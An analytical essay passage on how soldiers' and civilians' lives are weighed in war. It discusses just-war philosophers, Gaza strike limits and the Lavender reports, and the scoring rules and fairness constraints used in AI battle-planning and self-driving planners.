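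Suppose that, on average, Close Engagement would kill ten soldiers and no civilians, while Distant Engagement would kill fifteen foreign civilians and no soldiers. Close Engagement has the lower death toll, but its weighted total could be higher if a soldier's death counts more than a foreign civilian's.

| How the planner counts deaths | Close Engagement | Distant Engagement | Lower total |
|---|---|---|---|
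| Everyone counts once | 10 | 15 | Close |
| Each soldier counts one and a half times | 15 | 15 | Tie |
| Each soldier counts twice | 20 | 15 | Distant |
| Foreign civilians do not count | 10 | 0 | Distant |

A staff could truthfully present either plan as the one that minimises casualties, if the commander did not ask whose casualties they had counted. In the last row, Distant Engagement would still be the preferred plan if it killed 15,000 civilians. A better forecast would not settle the choice, because two planners who agreed on every probability could still disagree about how to weight soldiers' lives against civilians' lives.

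The law of war does not set the relative weight of soldiers' and civilians' lives either. It forbids attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians compared with the military advantage, and it requires armies to take feasible precautions. Luban points out that it does not specify how much risk soldiers must accept. If protecting soldiers counts as a military advantage, more civilian deaths become lawful. But protecting soldiers cannot justify unlimited civilian deaths, because the legal limit on those deaths would then be meaningless.

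Comparing individual complaints gives a different result again. Suppose 200 soldiers would carry out Close Engagement, so each runs a 5% risk of death, and 3,000 civilians live in the area, so each runs a 0.5% risk under Distant Engagement. The soldier's complaint is ten times as large as the resident's. An ex ante contractualist who ignored the difference between soldiers and civilians would choose Distant Engagement, although it kills five more people. But if all fifteen deaths would occur in one building where twenty people are sheltering, each of them faces a 75% risk, and the comparison favours Close Engagement. A commander would therefore have to find out who is inside a building before using individual complaints to justify shelling it.

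### A citizen in uniform

Many Israelis believed that Asa Kasher, a philosopher who wrote the Israeli military's first ethical code, and Amos Yadlin, a general, had influenced the conduct of the Gaza operation. The two wrote a new code for fighting terrorism and explained its principles in two articles in 2005. The full code does not seem to have appeared anywhere, according to the Institute for Palestine Studies' *The Most Moral Army in the World*.

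They put the safety of Israeli soldiers below that of civilians under Israel's effective control, but above that of civilians elsewhere. They write that a combatant is "a citizen in uniform", whose life is as precious as anyone else's. They argue that the state has a duty to protect its citizens and the people it controls. Where it has no control, it is not responsible for terrorists living among other people, and it should not endanger its soldiers to make up for that.

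Kasher and Yadlin (2016), in *Human Life in the War on Terrorism*, defend this ranking by imagining a soldier who asks why the state is putting him in danger. They think the need to stop rockets from hitting Israeli towns gives him a good reason to go. But Kasher and Yadlin argue that the state needs a further justification for adding to that danger in order to spare the terrorists' neighbours, and they have not found a convincing one. They don't think it is enough to tell him that the neighbours aren't attacking anyone, because he isn't attacking uninvolved people either.

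In *Combatants' Life and Human Dignity*, Kasher argues that an army must keep casualties among its own troops low out of respect for human dignity, and not just to keep units fit for battle. In his view, a democracy must make every effort to reduce those casualties without compromising the mission.

This is a serious argument against treating soldiers as expendable, and it resembles the exposed company's complaint on the hill. But if soldiers' lives are worth as much as civilians' lives, the natural conclusion is that each life counts once, which would favour Close Engagement, with ten deaths instead of fifteen. Kasher and Yadlin need the argument about effective control to give their soldiers any priority.

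### Four groups of hostages

Michael Walzer and the philosopher Avishai Margalit criticized the ranking in 2009. In their main example, as Sloane describes it, the Lebanese militia Hezbollah captures Manara, an Israeli kibbutz near the border, and the army has to retake it. The civilians inside might be Israelis, foreign volunteers who support Israel, foreign protesters who oppose its policies, or Lebanese villagers whom Hezbollah has brought in as human shields. Margalit and Walzer think Israeli soldiers should take the same care in all four cases. In their view, Israel may inflict no more harm on the other groups than it would accept if its own citizens were in the kibbutz.

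Kasher and Yadlin replied in a letter to The New York Review of Books that the example is irrelevant because Manara is in Israel and so under its effective control. Margalit and Walzer answered, surely correctly, that an army in control of a place does not have to fight its way in. If the soldiers owe extra care to villagers in Manara, the soldiers need a reason other than control to deny it to the same villagers a few miles away in Lebanon.

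Both sides agree that an army should make some effort to spare civilians. Kasher and Yadlin point out that Israel dropped leaflets, made more than 150,000 warning phone calls and fired non-lethal warning shots in Gaza. They count these measures as the "cost" that soldiers must bear under Walzer's own theory, and they deny that it has to include danger. Margalit and Walzer recall that American forces in Vietnam also warned civilians to leave areas they were about to attack. Some civilians always stayed, because they were old, ill, caring for somebody or had nowhere to go. An army that has sent warnings must therefore try to find out who is left, which usually puts soldiers at risk.

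Luban retells an example of Walzer's from the First World War. Frank Richards, a British soldier, had orders to throw grenades into French cellars in case Germans were hiding there. He shouted a warning first so that any civilians could come out, although Germans could have come out shooting. Walzer thinks we should expect this of a soldier, and does not regard it as heroism.

Kasher and Yadlin object that Walzer's demand for "some risk" is too vague to be an order. They argue that each commander would apply it differently, and that soldiers deserve a clear answer about why they are in danger. They add that trying to separate fighters from their neighbours can give away the soldiers' positions and ruin the mission, and Walzer agrees that soldiers need not ruin the mission this way. Kasher and Yadlin deny that they demand zero risk, and say the choice is between justified and excessive risk.

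The complaint about vagueness applies to both sides, because "excessive risk" is no more precise than "some risk". It is also hard to believe that every useful precaution would ruin the mission, since Richards could shout a warning and still clear the cellars.

In January 2009, Israeli tank shells hit the Gaza home of Ezzeldeen Abu al-Aish, a Palestinian doctor, killing three of his daughters and a niece. The defence ministry said that soldiers had seen suspicious figures on the third floor and thought they were directing a sniper in another building. It also blamed the doctor for not leaving. The historian Zeev Sternhell, who described the case in a letter, asked where the family could have gone, since soldiers treated people moving in the streets as enemies. Margalit and Walzer thought the Israeli military's official position was closer to theirs than to Kasher and Yadlin's, but that the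 troops had not followed it in this case.

Avineri raised a different objection, that no elected leader would claim to protect enemy civilians as carefully as his own, and that no American was asking the United States to take as much care of Afghans as of people in Manhattan. Margalit and Walzer accept that a state owes its own people more protection. They claim only that when it attacks, it must take the same care not to kill civilians, whatever their nationality.

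Sloane finds this rule unreliable as a legal standard because a cruel government might readily sacrifice its own citizens, and the rule would then let it be just as careless with everyone else's. He also says that no army has ever treated enemy civilians as it treats its own. His first point shows that the rule must be combined with some fixed limit on civilian harm. Because his second point describes what armies do, it is a good reason to doubt that states would accept the rule as law but a poor reason to think the rule morally wrong.

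### What a state's duty cannot permit

McMahan accepts Margalit and Walzer's conclusion but rejects most of the reasoning on both sides. He imagines his mother sending him on a dangerous errand and, because she has a special duty to protect him, telling him to keep himself safe even if that means harming people in the street. Her instructions don't entitle him to do anything to those people that an orphan would not be entitled to do. In the same way, a state's duty to protect its soldiers cannot entitle them to kill foreign civilians whom they would otherwise have to spare. If it could, Israeli soldiers would have a permission that Palestinian fighters could never have, however just their cause, because those fighters have no state.

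Kasher and Yadlin might mean only that a state may not ask its citizens to die for foreigners. McMahan answers that if a sacrifice is too great for a state to demand of its own people in their own defence, it is certainly too great to impose on outsiders. In the worst case, the state would have to accept defeat.

A defender of force protection can reply that this rewards the side that hides among civilians. Kasher and Yadlin place responsibility for the danger first on the terrorists who create it. McMahan agrees that such people deserve most of the blame. But their guilt doesn't weaken the claims of the family upstairs, who did not invite them. A better argument is that if fighters learn that an army holds back whenever civilians are near, they have more reason to stay near civilians, and more civilians may die in later battles. A commander could include those deaths in the forecast, but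 would need evidence of how many there would be.

McMahan also criticizes Margalit and Walzer's theory. They say that soldiers are legitimate targets because they can injure people. McMahan objects that a police officer doesn't become a legitimate target for a gunman just because the officer can injure him. They also say that soldiers should bear the risks because this limits violence. McMahan replies that if limiting violence were the main aim, a country could often achieve it by surrendering to an invader. He thinks a just war should aim to protect innocent people from wrongdoers, even if that requires more violence.

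### Beneficiaries and bystanders

McMahan's own account begins by distinguishing civilians who stand to benefit from an intervention from those who don't. Suppose a government has imprisoned a hundred innocent people and will kill fifty of them at random. An intervening army can prevent this in two ways. One would kill five of the prisoners as a side effect, and the other would kill five people in a neutral country. McMahan thinks the army should choose the first, because it raises each prisoner's chance of survival from 50% to 95%, which gives all of them reason to accept the risk. The neutral civilians would gain nothing from either rescue.

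He calls people in the prisoners' position expected beneficiaries. An army may expose them to some danger it could have taken on itself, because the fighting makes them safer overall. Bystanders have a stronger claim to protection, and an army may shift harm to them only if doing so greatly reduces the number of innocent people who die.

Kosovo's Albanians were expected to benefit from NATO's intervention, so NATO was entitled to make them share the risk. But McMahan gives other reasons why soldiers should accept danger to avoid killing civilians, even those they are rescuing.

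The first reason is that it is their job. Suppose a police officer can stop a gang from beating someone either by getting slightly hurt herself or by causing the victim a somewhat greater injury. She should choose the first option, though a passer-by with no duty to help could choose the second. McMahan extends this to most conscripts, since people who are justly conscripted have a duty to take on the role. This step matters a good deal because most Israeli soldiers are conscripts, as another letter to The New York Review of Books pointed out. Someone who thinks the state may conscript people only to defend their own country will not accept the step for a war like Kosovo.

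The second is that it is generally worse to kill than to let someone die. A soldier who shells a house to avoid entering it kills the family inside, but if he enters and dies, the enemy has killed him. Kasher and Yadlin deny that this distinction matters much here, because when a democratic state could protect its citizens, letting them die is practically the same as killing them. McMahan says they are assuming what they need to prove, namely that the duty to protect citizens comes before the duty not to kill innocent people.

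Soldiers defending their own country have a further reason to protect the civilians around them, because they have ties to those civilians and are usually better able to fight. This reason does not apply to foreign civilians.

McMahan concludes that NATO was wrong to shift all of the risk to civilians when it could have shifted only some. He thinks Israel's conduct was less defensible because the civilians in Gaza were bystanders, not people Israel was fighting to save. Kasher and Yadlin contrast Gaza with Afghanistan, where American forces were supposed to be fighting for the benefit of the Afghan population, and argue that Israel has no such aim in Gaza. They seem to think an army owes local people more when it fights on their behalf, which is nearly the opposite of McMahan's view that fighting on their behalf weakens their immunity but does not remove it.

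In the example of ten soldiers and fifteen civilians, McMahan's reasons favour Close Engagement, and so does counting every death equally. If Distant Engagement would kill only six civilians, it would have the lower expected total, but a commander who followed McMahan would still have a reason to reject it and lose ten soldiers instead. McMahan raises a similar case in which soldiers can either kill two civilians or fight in a way that spares them but leads to the deaths of four soldiers. He says the usual rules of war do not settle this case because the attack that kills the two civilians could be well aimed, necessary and proportionate. He calls for a new principle of just distribution between soldiers and civilians but does not say how many soldiers a commander should lose to avoid killing one civilian.

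He also accepts an exception when an army needs its soldiers alive to win and losing them would lead to the deaths of more innocent people later. A commander may then protect them even if this does more harm to civilians. But that argument depends on what the soldiers will go on to do, and it applies equally when the civilians are the soldiers' compatriots.

### Whether nationality changes the weights

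The philosophers Frances Kamm and Thomas Hurka ask whose civilians should count for more. In *Proportionality in the Morality of War*, Hurka argues that an attack is wrong if its harm is out of proportion to the good it does, and that only certain goods count. Ending a recession, for example, would not help justify a war. Saving lives does count, and Hurka thinks that a government may give its own citizens' lives extra weight.

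Sloane explains that a father may save his daughter rather than several strangers, and that citizens, though not as close as parents and children, may also show each other some partiality. Margalit and Walzer would answer that the father may not kill strangers to save his daughter. Hurka replies that killing reduces the partiality the father may show but does not remove it. Hurka does not claim to know an exact rate, such as 2.7 enemy lives for each of ours.

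Kamm imagines a pilot fighting a just war who can achieve the same result with either of two bombings. As a side effect, one would kill 100 civilians from his own country and the other would kill 200 enemy civilians. She thinks he should choose the second. If we express this as weights, each compatriot must count for more than two enemy civilians.

Lefkowitz rejects Kamm's argument, which compares the pilot's country to a person who can turn a runaway trolley away from herself and towards a stranger. That person would otherwise die, whereas the country would almost certainly survive losing 100 citizens. Even if she may save herself, it does not follow that the pilot has a duty to spare his compatriots. Lefkowitz also notes that if compatriots count for more, pilots may fly higher over enemy towns than over their own. The French crews who flew low over France could then have stayed at a safer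 height over Germany, although the people below had just as much to lose.

McMahan thinks it is more than merely excusable for a mother to save her child even if this unavoidably kills a bystander, but he doubts that soldiers are close enough to their fellow citizens for the same reasoning to apply. If soldiers must kill either some of the citizens they are defending or an equal number of neutral civilians, he says they should kill their own citizens, who stand to benefit from the defence, though he knows many people will find this unacceptable. If enemy civilians seem to count for less, he thinks the best explanation is that some of them share responsibility for an unjust war. That would justify giving less weight to those individuals, but not to everyone in a town, including its children.

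Hurka's argument concerns civilians on both sides, so even if he is right, it does not show that a soldier's life should count twice as much as a foreign civilian's. Anyone defending that conclusion must also explain why a soldier's job does not reduce the priority he gets as a fellow citizen. Luban adds that a soldier under fire naturally prefers his own life, but the officer who writes the rules of engagement at headquarters lacks that personal reason. Parfit said much the same about the bystander who holds the drug.

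### What Americans say they would trade

In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested how the American public weighs its soldiers' lives against foreign civilians' lives. In July 2015 the polling company YouGov asked a representative sample of Americans to imagine a war that Iran had started by attacking an American ship. The United States could either continue a ground invasion, which would kill about 20,000 American soldiers, or bomb an Iranian city to shock the government into surrendering. The description of the bombing varied between respondents.

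When a nuclear strike would kill 100,000 civilians, about 56% preferred it to the invasion. When it would kill two million, just under half preferred it, but about 60% said they would approve if the president ordered it. About two-thirds favoured conventional bombing that would kill 100,000.

Accepting two million civilian deaths to save 20,000 soldiers means weighting a soldier's life at least 100 times as heavily as a civilian's. But approval of the nuclear strike was almost the same when it would kill 100,000 people, which implies a weight of only five. Most respondents seem unlikely to have applied a fixed rate. The scenarios also involved deliberately bombing a city, which Kasher and Yadlin would condemn along with their critics, so we can't infer from the answers how people would weigh deaths that are side effects of an attack on fighters.

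Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery repeated part of the experiment for *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020) and found less support for the bombing when the survey prompted people to think about law and ethics. Sagan and Valentino later joined Janina Dill in surveying people in Britain, France, Israel and the United States, and again found that many were willing to kill foreign civilians on a large scale. These surveys help explain why governments expect voters to forgive the deaths of foreign civilians more readily than those of their own soldiers, though they don't show that voters are right to do so.

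### Twenty civilians for one fighter

After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, killing about 1,200 people, the Israeli military reportedly set explicit limits on how many civilians a strike could be expected to kill. In April 2024 *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. Some of them said that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior fighter, and more than 100 for a senior commander. According to the same report, a program called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected fighters, and officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds checking a name before approving a strike.

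In December 2024 *The New York Times* reported that an order issued on 7 October 2023 had let mid-ranking Israeli officers approve strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk, and that the military had tightened the rules again within weeks. The newspaper said that in earlier wars officers had rarely been allowed to endanger so many civilians in a strike on an ordinary fighter.

The Israeli military denied using artificial intelligence to identify terrorists. It said that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence, that analysts had to examine each target independently, and that officers weighed expected civilian harm separately for each strike. It told *The New York Times* that its rules had changed after 7 October but its forces had followed the law.

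A limit of 20 is a maximum, so it doesn't show how many civilians died in a typical strike. But it does imply a weight for civilian lives against Israeli lives, which depends on how many lives the strike saves. If killing one junior fighter would save a tenth of an Israeli life on average, a strike expected to kill 20 civilians would mean 200 civilian deaths for each Israeli life saved. If the fighter would otherwise have killed five people, the ratio would be four to one. An officer who knows only the limit can't tell which ratio he is approving.

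Like Churchill's limit of 100 deaths for each French railway target, a limit on civilian deaths per strike does not cap the total. With 50 targets, a limit of 20 allows up to 1,000 deaths. If software helps analysts find 1,000 targets, the same limit allows up to 20,000, even though nobody has decided that a civilian's life is worth less.

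## What planning software is told to minimise

If the reports from Gaza are right, officers set the limit on civilian deaths and software only helped to find the targets. Planning software can do more, because it proposes whole courses of action and may rank them before a commander sees any. It needs some measure of a good plan to rank them, and if that measure leaves out who bears the danger, the software can rank Plan Concentrated first without anyone deciding to expose one company.

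Nobody has shown that any of the tools below produces better strategy than a human staff. The developers of several tools have not published what their software optimises.

### Ten points for a lost unit

COA-GPT is an early tool tested with a published scoring rule. In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo a mission, a description of the ground, a list of friendly and enemy units and excerpts from military doctrine. Within seconds, the model returned a plan with a name, a short summary and an order for each unit. A person could then ask for changes in ordinary language.

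The two researchers, from the US Army Research Laboratory, tested the plans in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II. Sixteen friendly units had to cross a river, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective. A plan gained ten points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed. It lost ten for each friendly unit destroyed and each one that retreated over a bridge.

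Casualties therefore count, but losing a friendly unit lowers the score only as much as destroying an enemy unit raises it. Suppose two plans both get all 16 units across. One destroys ten enemy units and loses two, while the other destroys all 17 and loses nine. Both score 240. A unit that saves itself by retreating over a bridge lowers the score as much as one that stays and is destroyed. The score doesn't depend on which units are destroyed, and it doesn't include civilians.

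This score served only to compare finished plans, and GPT-4 Turbo did not try to maximise it. Its mission was to cross the river, destroy all hostile forces and take the objective, with no mention of keeping losses low. Even without human feedback, the text-only version of COA-GPT scored higher on average than earlier AI methods, one of which had needed 112,000 simulated battles to learn the scenario. But it also lost more friendly units than those methods did. With human feedback, COA-GPT's best version came within 3.4% of a human expert's average score, but the expert lost the fewest friendly units and destroyed the most enemy ones. Goecks and Waytowich think COA-GPT's losses may have been higher because it gave each unit a single order at the start, whereas the expert and the other AI methods could change orders throughout the battle.

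The human feedback affected who faced danger. For example, one instruction sent only the scout unit to control a particular bridge. The published measures are total losses, so they don't show how often the scout survived.

Gallitelli, in *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, uses COA-GPT to warn against relying too much on numbers, and recalls the "body count" by which Robert McNamara's Pentagon measured success in Vietnam. The warning applies to a score that rewards killing an enemy unit as much as preserving one's own. But a commander needs numbers to tell how unevenly a plan distributes the danger, so the remedy here is to report more of them, starting with the risk to each unit.

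### Three hundred options for each problem

The US Air Force's DASH experiments began in April 2025 with two weeks in Las Vegas, where companies and Air Force programmers built tools for the officers who direct air battles, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*. DASH 2 dealt with choosing the best available weapon for a target. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

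That is about 300 solutions per problem, far more than an officer could read in a battle, so their order matters a great deal. Collins (2026), in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*, says the tools ranked their recommendations by the situation and the commander's intent. The Air Force has not published a formula for this ranking.

Henley says the software is about as accurate as people. In one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Major General Robert Claude was more cautious, telling reporters that for the foreseeable future people would have to check whether the plans were viable (Breaking Defense, 2025). The same report put the tools' speed at about 400 times that of human staff. *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, gives times of 10 seconds for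 the software and 16 minutes for people, which is closer to 100 times. It adds that some plans ignored necessary factors, such as the effect of the weather on infrared-guided weapons.

DASH 3 moved on to full courses of action, and its best tool produced the 97% viability figure. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that at least one tool also made fewer errors than the human planners. The simulation did not fully include the weather, so the organisers had to announce events such as airfield closures by hand. The Air Force Test Center lists risk, fuel and time among the things the tools considered, but doesn't say whether this meant risk to aircrew, aircraft or the mission. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, gave the example of a bomber that can approach a target by several routes, each with its own risks. This suggests that the tools could in principle compare the danger to particular crews.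 But neither of the official accounts of DASH 2 and DASH 3 mentions casualties or says that the tools reported risk by unit.

The Air Force held a larger experiment in May 2026. It was still analysing the data in July, but Ohlund said the early results again showed faster decisions (Host, 2026, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment*). Faster planning does not necessarily produce plans that kill fewer people.

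Thunderforge comes closer to choosing how to fight a war. Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025) reports that the Defense Innovation Unit, which links the Pentagon with Silicon Valley, chose Scale AI to lead work on the prototype with Anduril and Microsoft. The American military headquarters for the Indo-Pacific and Europe were to use it first. DefenseScoop (2025) says the system should draft operations plans, run automated wargames of courses of action and compare their advantages, disadvantages and risks. According to Defense One (2025), it will also help to allocate resources across a theatre of war. Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* says the Indo-Pacific headquarters planned to use it in its annual Pacific Sentry exercise.

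Thunderforge's optimisation criteria are not public. Its developers don't appear to have published test results or said whether "risks" include a casualty forecast for each unit. According to the contract announcement, quoted by MeriTalk, AI agents will "refine proposed courses of action". Refining a plan requires a standard for judging one version better than another. If nobody includes the distribution of risk in that standard, the agents could refine Plan Spread into Plan Concentrated and record the change as an improvement.

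### Copying a trusted medic

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, took a different approach in its In the Moment program, which began with battlefield triage (deciding which of the wounded to treat first). DARPA (2022) planned to give difficult scenarios to trusted people, record the attributes behind their decisions, and compare their answers with an algorithm's answers to the same scenarios.

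The algorithm is therefore meant to decide as a trusted person would, and to save the most lives only if that person would try to. Turek, in *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program*, says that a numerical alignment score is meant to help people trust such systems appropriately, where trust means being willing to hand over difficult decisions. *Aligning to Human Decision-Makers in Military Medical Triage* adds that the program focuses on situations where human experts disagree. An algorithm may then have no agreed answer to find.

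Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* says the company's algorithms matched human decision-makers on several attributes in the first phase, outperformed baseline models and earned higher trust ratings. This is a contractor's account of its own work. The second phase would have been more relevant here because DARPA (2023) said it would cover mass-casualty events, where treating one patient can deprive several others of their chance. However, Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes the second phase as work on cybersecurity.

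The same method could make planning software consider how risk is distributed without anyone writing a formula. Software aligned with a commander who disliked concentrated risk would rank Plan Spread first, and software aligned with a different commander would rank Plan Concentrated first. However, each commander might trust the software because it agreed with him. The exposed company would also find it harder to challenge the decision, because there would be no stated limit or weight to dispute.

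### A cap, a penalty and a worst-off rule

For a developer who prefers an explicit rule, the simplest option is to cap each person's risk and then choose the plan with the fewest expected deaths among those that meet the cap. A 10% cap excludes Plan Concentrated, whose exposed soldiers face a 30% risk, and leaves Plan Spread.

The second option is to minimise expected deaths plus a penalty of L times the highest individual risk. Plan Spread then scores 40 + 0.04L and Plan Concentrated scores 30 + 0.30L. The scores are equal when 0.26L = 10, so the software chooses Spread when L is above about 38.5. At that value, lowering the highest risk by one percentage point improves the score as much as preventing about 0.385 expected deaths.

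| | Expected deaths | Highest risk | Allowed by a 10% cap? | Score if L = 20 | Score if L = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan Spread | 40 | 4% | Yes | 40.8 | 42 |
| Plan Concentrated | 30 | 30% | No | 36 | 45 |
| Thirty soldiers sent to certain death | 30 | 100% | No | 50 | 80 |

The third option is to minimise the highest individual risk. If the worst-off soldiers face the same risk under both plans, the software compares the next worst-off, and so on. This rule also chooses Spread, because the highest individual risk is 4% under Spread and 30% under the other plan.

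Like the other two rules, a cap can give bad results. It takes no account of how many people are at or just below the limit, so a 10% cap would allow a plan that gave all 1,000 soldiers a 10% risk (100 expected deaths) but exclude one that gave a single soldier an 11% risk and kept everyone else safe. The period the cap covers also matters. A soldier who takes part in Plan Spread three times runs an 11.5% risk overall (1 − 0.96³), so a 10% cap for the whole campaign would forbid the third attack.

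The penalty has less influence when the software plans more operations together. Suppose ten forces, each with 1,000 soldiers, have to take ten identical hills. The expected deaths rise to 400 under Spread and 300 under Concentrated, but the highest individual risks stay the same. With L at 50, the software would choose Spread if it planned each hill separately, but Concentrated if it planned all ten together. A developer can avoid this by using average risk instead of total deaths and rescaling L to match.

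The worst-off rule is the most extreme of the three. If Spread gave every soldier a 29% risk, it would have 290 expected deaths, compared with 30 under Concentrated, but the rule would still select Spread. Even an ex ante contractualist would switch to Concentrated once the risk under Spread passed 15%.

### The price of fairness

The price of fairness is the extra loss accepted to satisfy a fairness rule. A 10% cap, an L of 50 and the worst-off rule each raise expected deaths on the hill from 30 to 40, an increase of a third.

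The number of expected deaths that the cap adds depends on which plans are available. Suppose a longer search finds a plan in which three companies share the attack, so that 300 soldiers each run a 10% risk. This plan also has 30 expected deaths, and it satisfies the cap, so fairness by that standard would add no expected deaths. Software that minimised only expected deaths might still show the commander only Concentrated. Applying the cap during the search is therefore better than applying it to a short list afterwards.

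A commander also needs to see two columns, one for expected deaths and one for the highest risk in any unit. If the software shows only that Plan Spread ranked first, he doesn't know that he is accepting ten extra deaths to protect the exposed company, and if it shows only expected deaths, he doesn't know that there is an exposed company.

### Why equal risks can mean a gamble

A planner might try to avoid these rules by counting the twentieth death as more or less serious than the first. Ralph Keeney's 1980 paper, *Equity and Public Risk*, shows that anyone who scores only the number of deaths and prefers equal risks must also prefer a gamble on that number to a certain toll with the same average.

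For example, if two people's risks of death are (1, 0), one is certain to die and the other is safe, so there is exactly one death. If their risks are (½, ½) and their outcomes are independent, there may be no deaths, one or two, with probabilities of ¼, ½ and ¼. The expected number of deaths is one in both cases.

Now let u(0), u(1) and u(2) be the values that somebody places on zero, one and two deaths. The unequal risks are worth u(1). The equal risks are worth ¼u(0) + ½u(1) + ¼u(2). To prefer the equal risks, this person must think that

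¼u(0) + ½u(1) + ¼u(2) > u(1),

which simplifies to

½u(0) + ½u(2) > u(1).

Someone who prefers equal risks must also prefer an even gamble between no deaths and two deaths to one certain death. This means that the first death matters more to him than the second. Someone who wants to avoid catastrophes prefers the one certain death to the gamble, so he must prefer unequal risks.

The same thing happens with smaller changes. Suppose two people face independent risks of death, which move from 30% and 10% to 20% each. The chance that both die rises from 3% to 4%, and the chance that neither dies rises from 63% to 64%, while the chance of exactly one death falls from 34% to 32%. Moving two independent risks closer together while keeping their total the same always makes it more likely that both people die and more likely that neither does.

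Keeney's result applies to rules that score only the number of deaths. The penalty in the last section also depends on each person's risk, so a commander can use it without liking gambles. *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* and *Technical Note—Measuring Equity in Public Risk* likewise include fairness separately in their measures. This seems better than pretending that the second death is less serious than the first. But a developer can't simply add every attractive idea of fairness, because some may conflict. *Equity Axioms for Public Risks* applies six of these ideas to a society of two people and works out which can hold together.

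### People who live or die together

Keeney's result also depends on people's fates being independent. The table compares different ways of giving two people a 50% risk each.

| | Nobody dies | One dies | Both die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent risks | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| A coin toss decides which one dies | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Both are in the same vehicle, which one shell may destroy | 50% | 0% | 50% |

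With the coin toss, their risks are equal and the number of deaths is certain. With the vehicle, the number of deaths is more uncertain than it would be if their risks were independent. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* argues that Keeney's result has limited relevance to real catastrophes because it assumes independent risks, and works out when greater equality and closer links between people's fates make a catastrophe more likely. Soldiers in the same vehicle or building often live or die together, so a planner can't calculate the range of possible death tolls from their individual risks alone.

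Gajdos and colleagues give an example with four passengers on a sinking ship and a lifeboat built for two. The skipper can draw lots for the seats, so that exactly two people die, or put everyone in the boat, which then has a 50% chance of sinking and killing all four. Each passenger has a 50% risk of dying either way. Someone who wants to avoid a catastrophe would draw lots, while someone who thinks it fairer for everyone to share the same fate would fill the boat.

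Gajdos and colleagues also describe two ways of loading another lifeboat that give every passenger the same risk and make each possible death toll equally likely. In one, a particular passenger would die alone if he died, and in the other, he would die with two companions. They think people care about this difference, so a measure that leaves it out is incomplete. It should probably rarely decide a battle plan, but an army has good reason to care whether its losses come one by one or destroy a whole company. Software that reports only individual risks and expected deaths would omit that information.

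### A car that weighs fairness

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a working planner for self-driving cars that combines a cap on risk, total risk and fairness. The software generates many possible paths for the next few moments. It estimates each road user's risk on every path by multiplying the probability of a collision by the expected harm, which is scored from 0 to 1. The harm estimate uses American crash records and accounts for speed, mass and the angle of impact, but not a person's age or sex.

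The software first discards any path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk. If every path exceeds it, the software chooses among them by risk alone, without counting comfort or travel time. A war planner would need a similar fallback, since a 3.5% cap would exclude both Spread and Concentrated. For the paths that remain, the risk score adds the average risk, the average difference in risk between pairs of people, and the greatest harm that anyone might suffer. A further term gives somewhat less weight to the risk to people responsible for the danger.

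The term for the greatest harm is meant to protect the worst-off, but it leaves out how likely the harm is. On the hill, the worst possible harm to a soldier is death under every plan, so this term has the same value for all of them. The other two terms vary between plans, and the table shows their sum with equal weights.

| | Average risk | Average difference between two soldiers | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
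| 3% for everyone | 0.030 | 0 | 0.030 |
| Plan Spread | 0.040 | 0 | 0.040 |
| Plan Concentrated | 0.030 | 0.054 | 0.084 |
| Thirty soldiers sent to certain death | 0.030 | 0.058 | 0.088 |

Plan Spread easily beats Plan Concentrated here, and would even if equality had only a fifth of the weight of average risk. But Bovens's square-root formula favoured Concentrated, so a developer's choice of formula can decide which plan a commander sees first. On the equality term, Concentrated scores almost as badly as sending thirty soldiers to certain death. Most people would see a much bigger difference between the two, and the worst-off rule would also produce one.

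The equality term can also improve a plan's score when the only change is that someone faces more risk. Suppose one road user has a 3% risk and the only other has none. With equal weights, their average risk and the difference between their risks add up to 0.045. If the safe person's risk rises to 1%, the sum falls to 0.040, although nobody is better off. A penalty on the highest individual risk avoids this, because that penalty never falls when somebody's risk rises.

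Geisslinger and colleagues ran their ethical planner through 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, weighting all its principles equally. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the risk to the car, and a standard planner, which ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, the car's own risk was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, but the risk to other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, was significantly lower under the ethical one. However, the total harm to other road users in simulated accidents was similar under these two planners. The researchers attributed this partly to errors in the risk model and partly to the small number of accidents. They did not test the responsibility term, because the other simulated road users didn't react to the car.

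These tests show that a planner protects other people better if it takes their risk into account. But they don't measure how much fairness adds to total risk. To measure that, the researchers would have had to compare their planner with one that minimised total risk and had no terms for equality or the worst-off. A military developer could make that comparison by planning the same simulated missions with and without a fairness rule and counting the deaths.

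Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, use a similar measure of risk in software that learns to drive from real traffic data. They report that it reduced risk more than the methods they compared it with. They set a limit on risk instead of a fixed penalty, and the software increases the penalty while the car exceeds the limit. A war planner could set L in the same way, by raising it until the chosen plan met the cap. But Li and Okhrin's limit applies to expected risk added up over time, so, like Churchill's limit on French deaths, it does not guarantee protection to each person.

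*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) criticises existing research on planning a car's movements for ignoring how risk looks to other road users. A car's planning software may rate cutting in front of a slower car as safe, while the people in the slower car feel in danger. The paper proposes a planner that can switch between the perspectives of everyone on the road.

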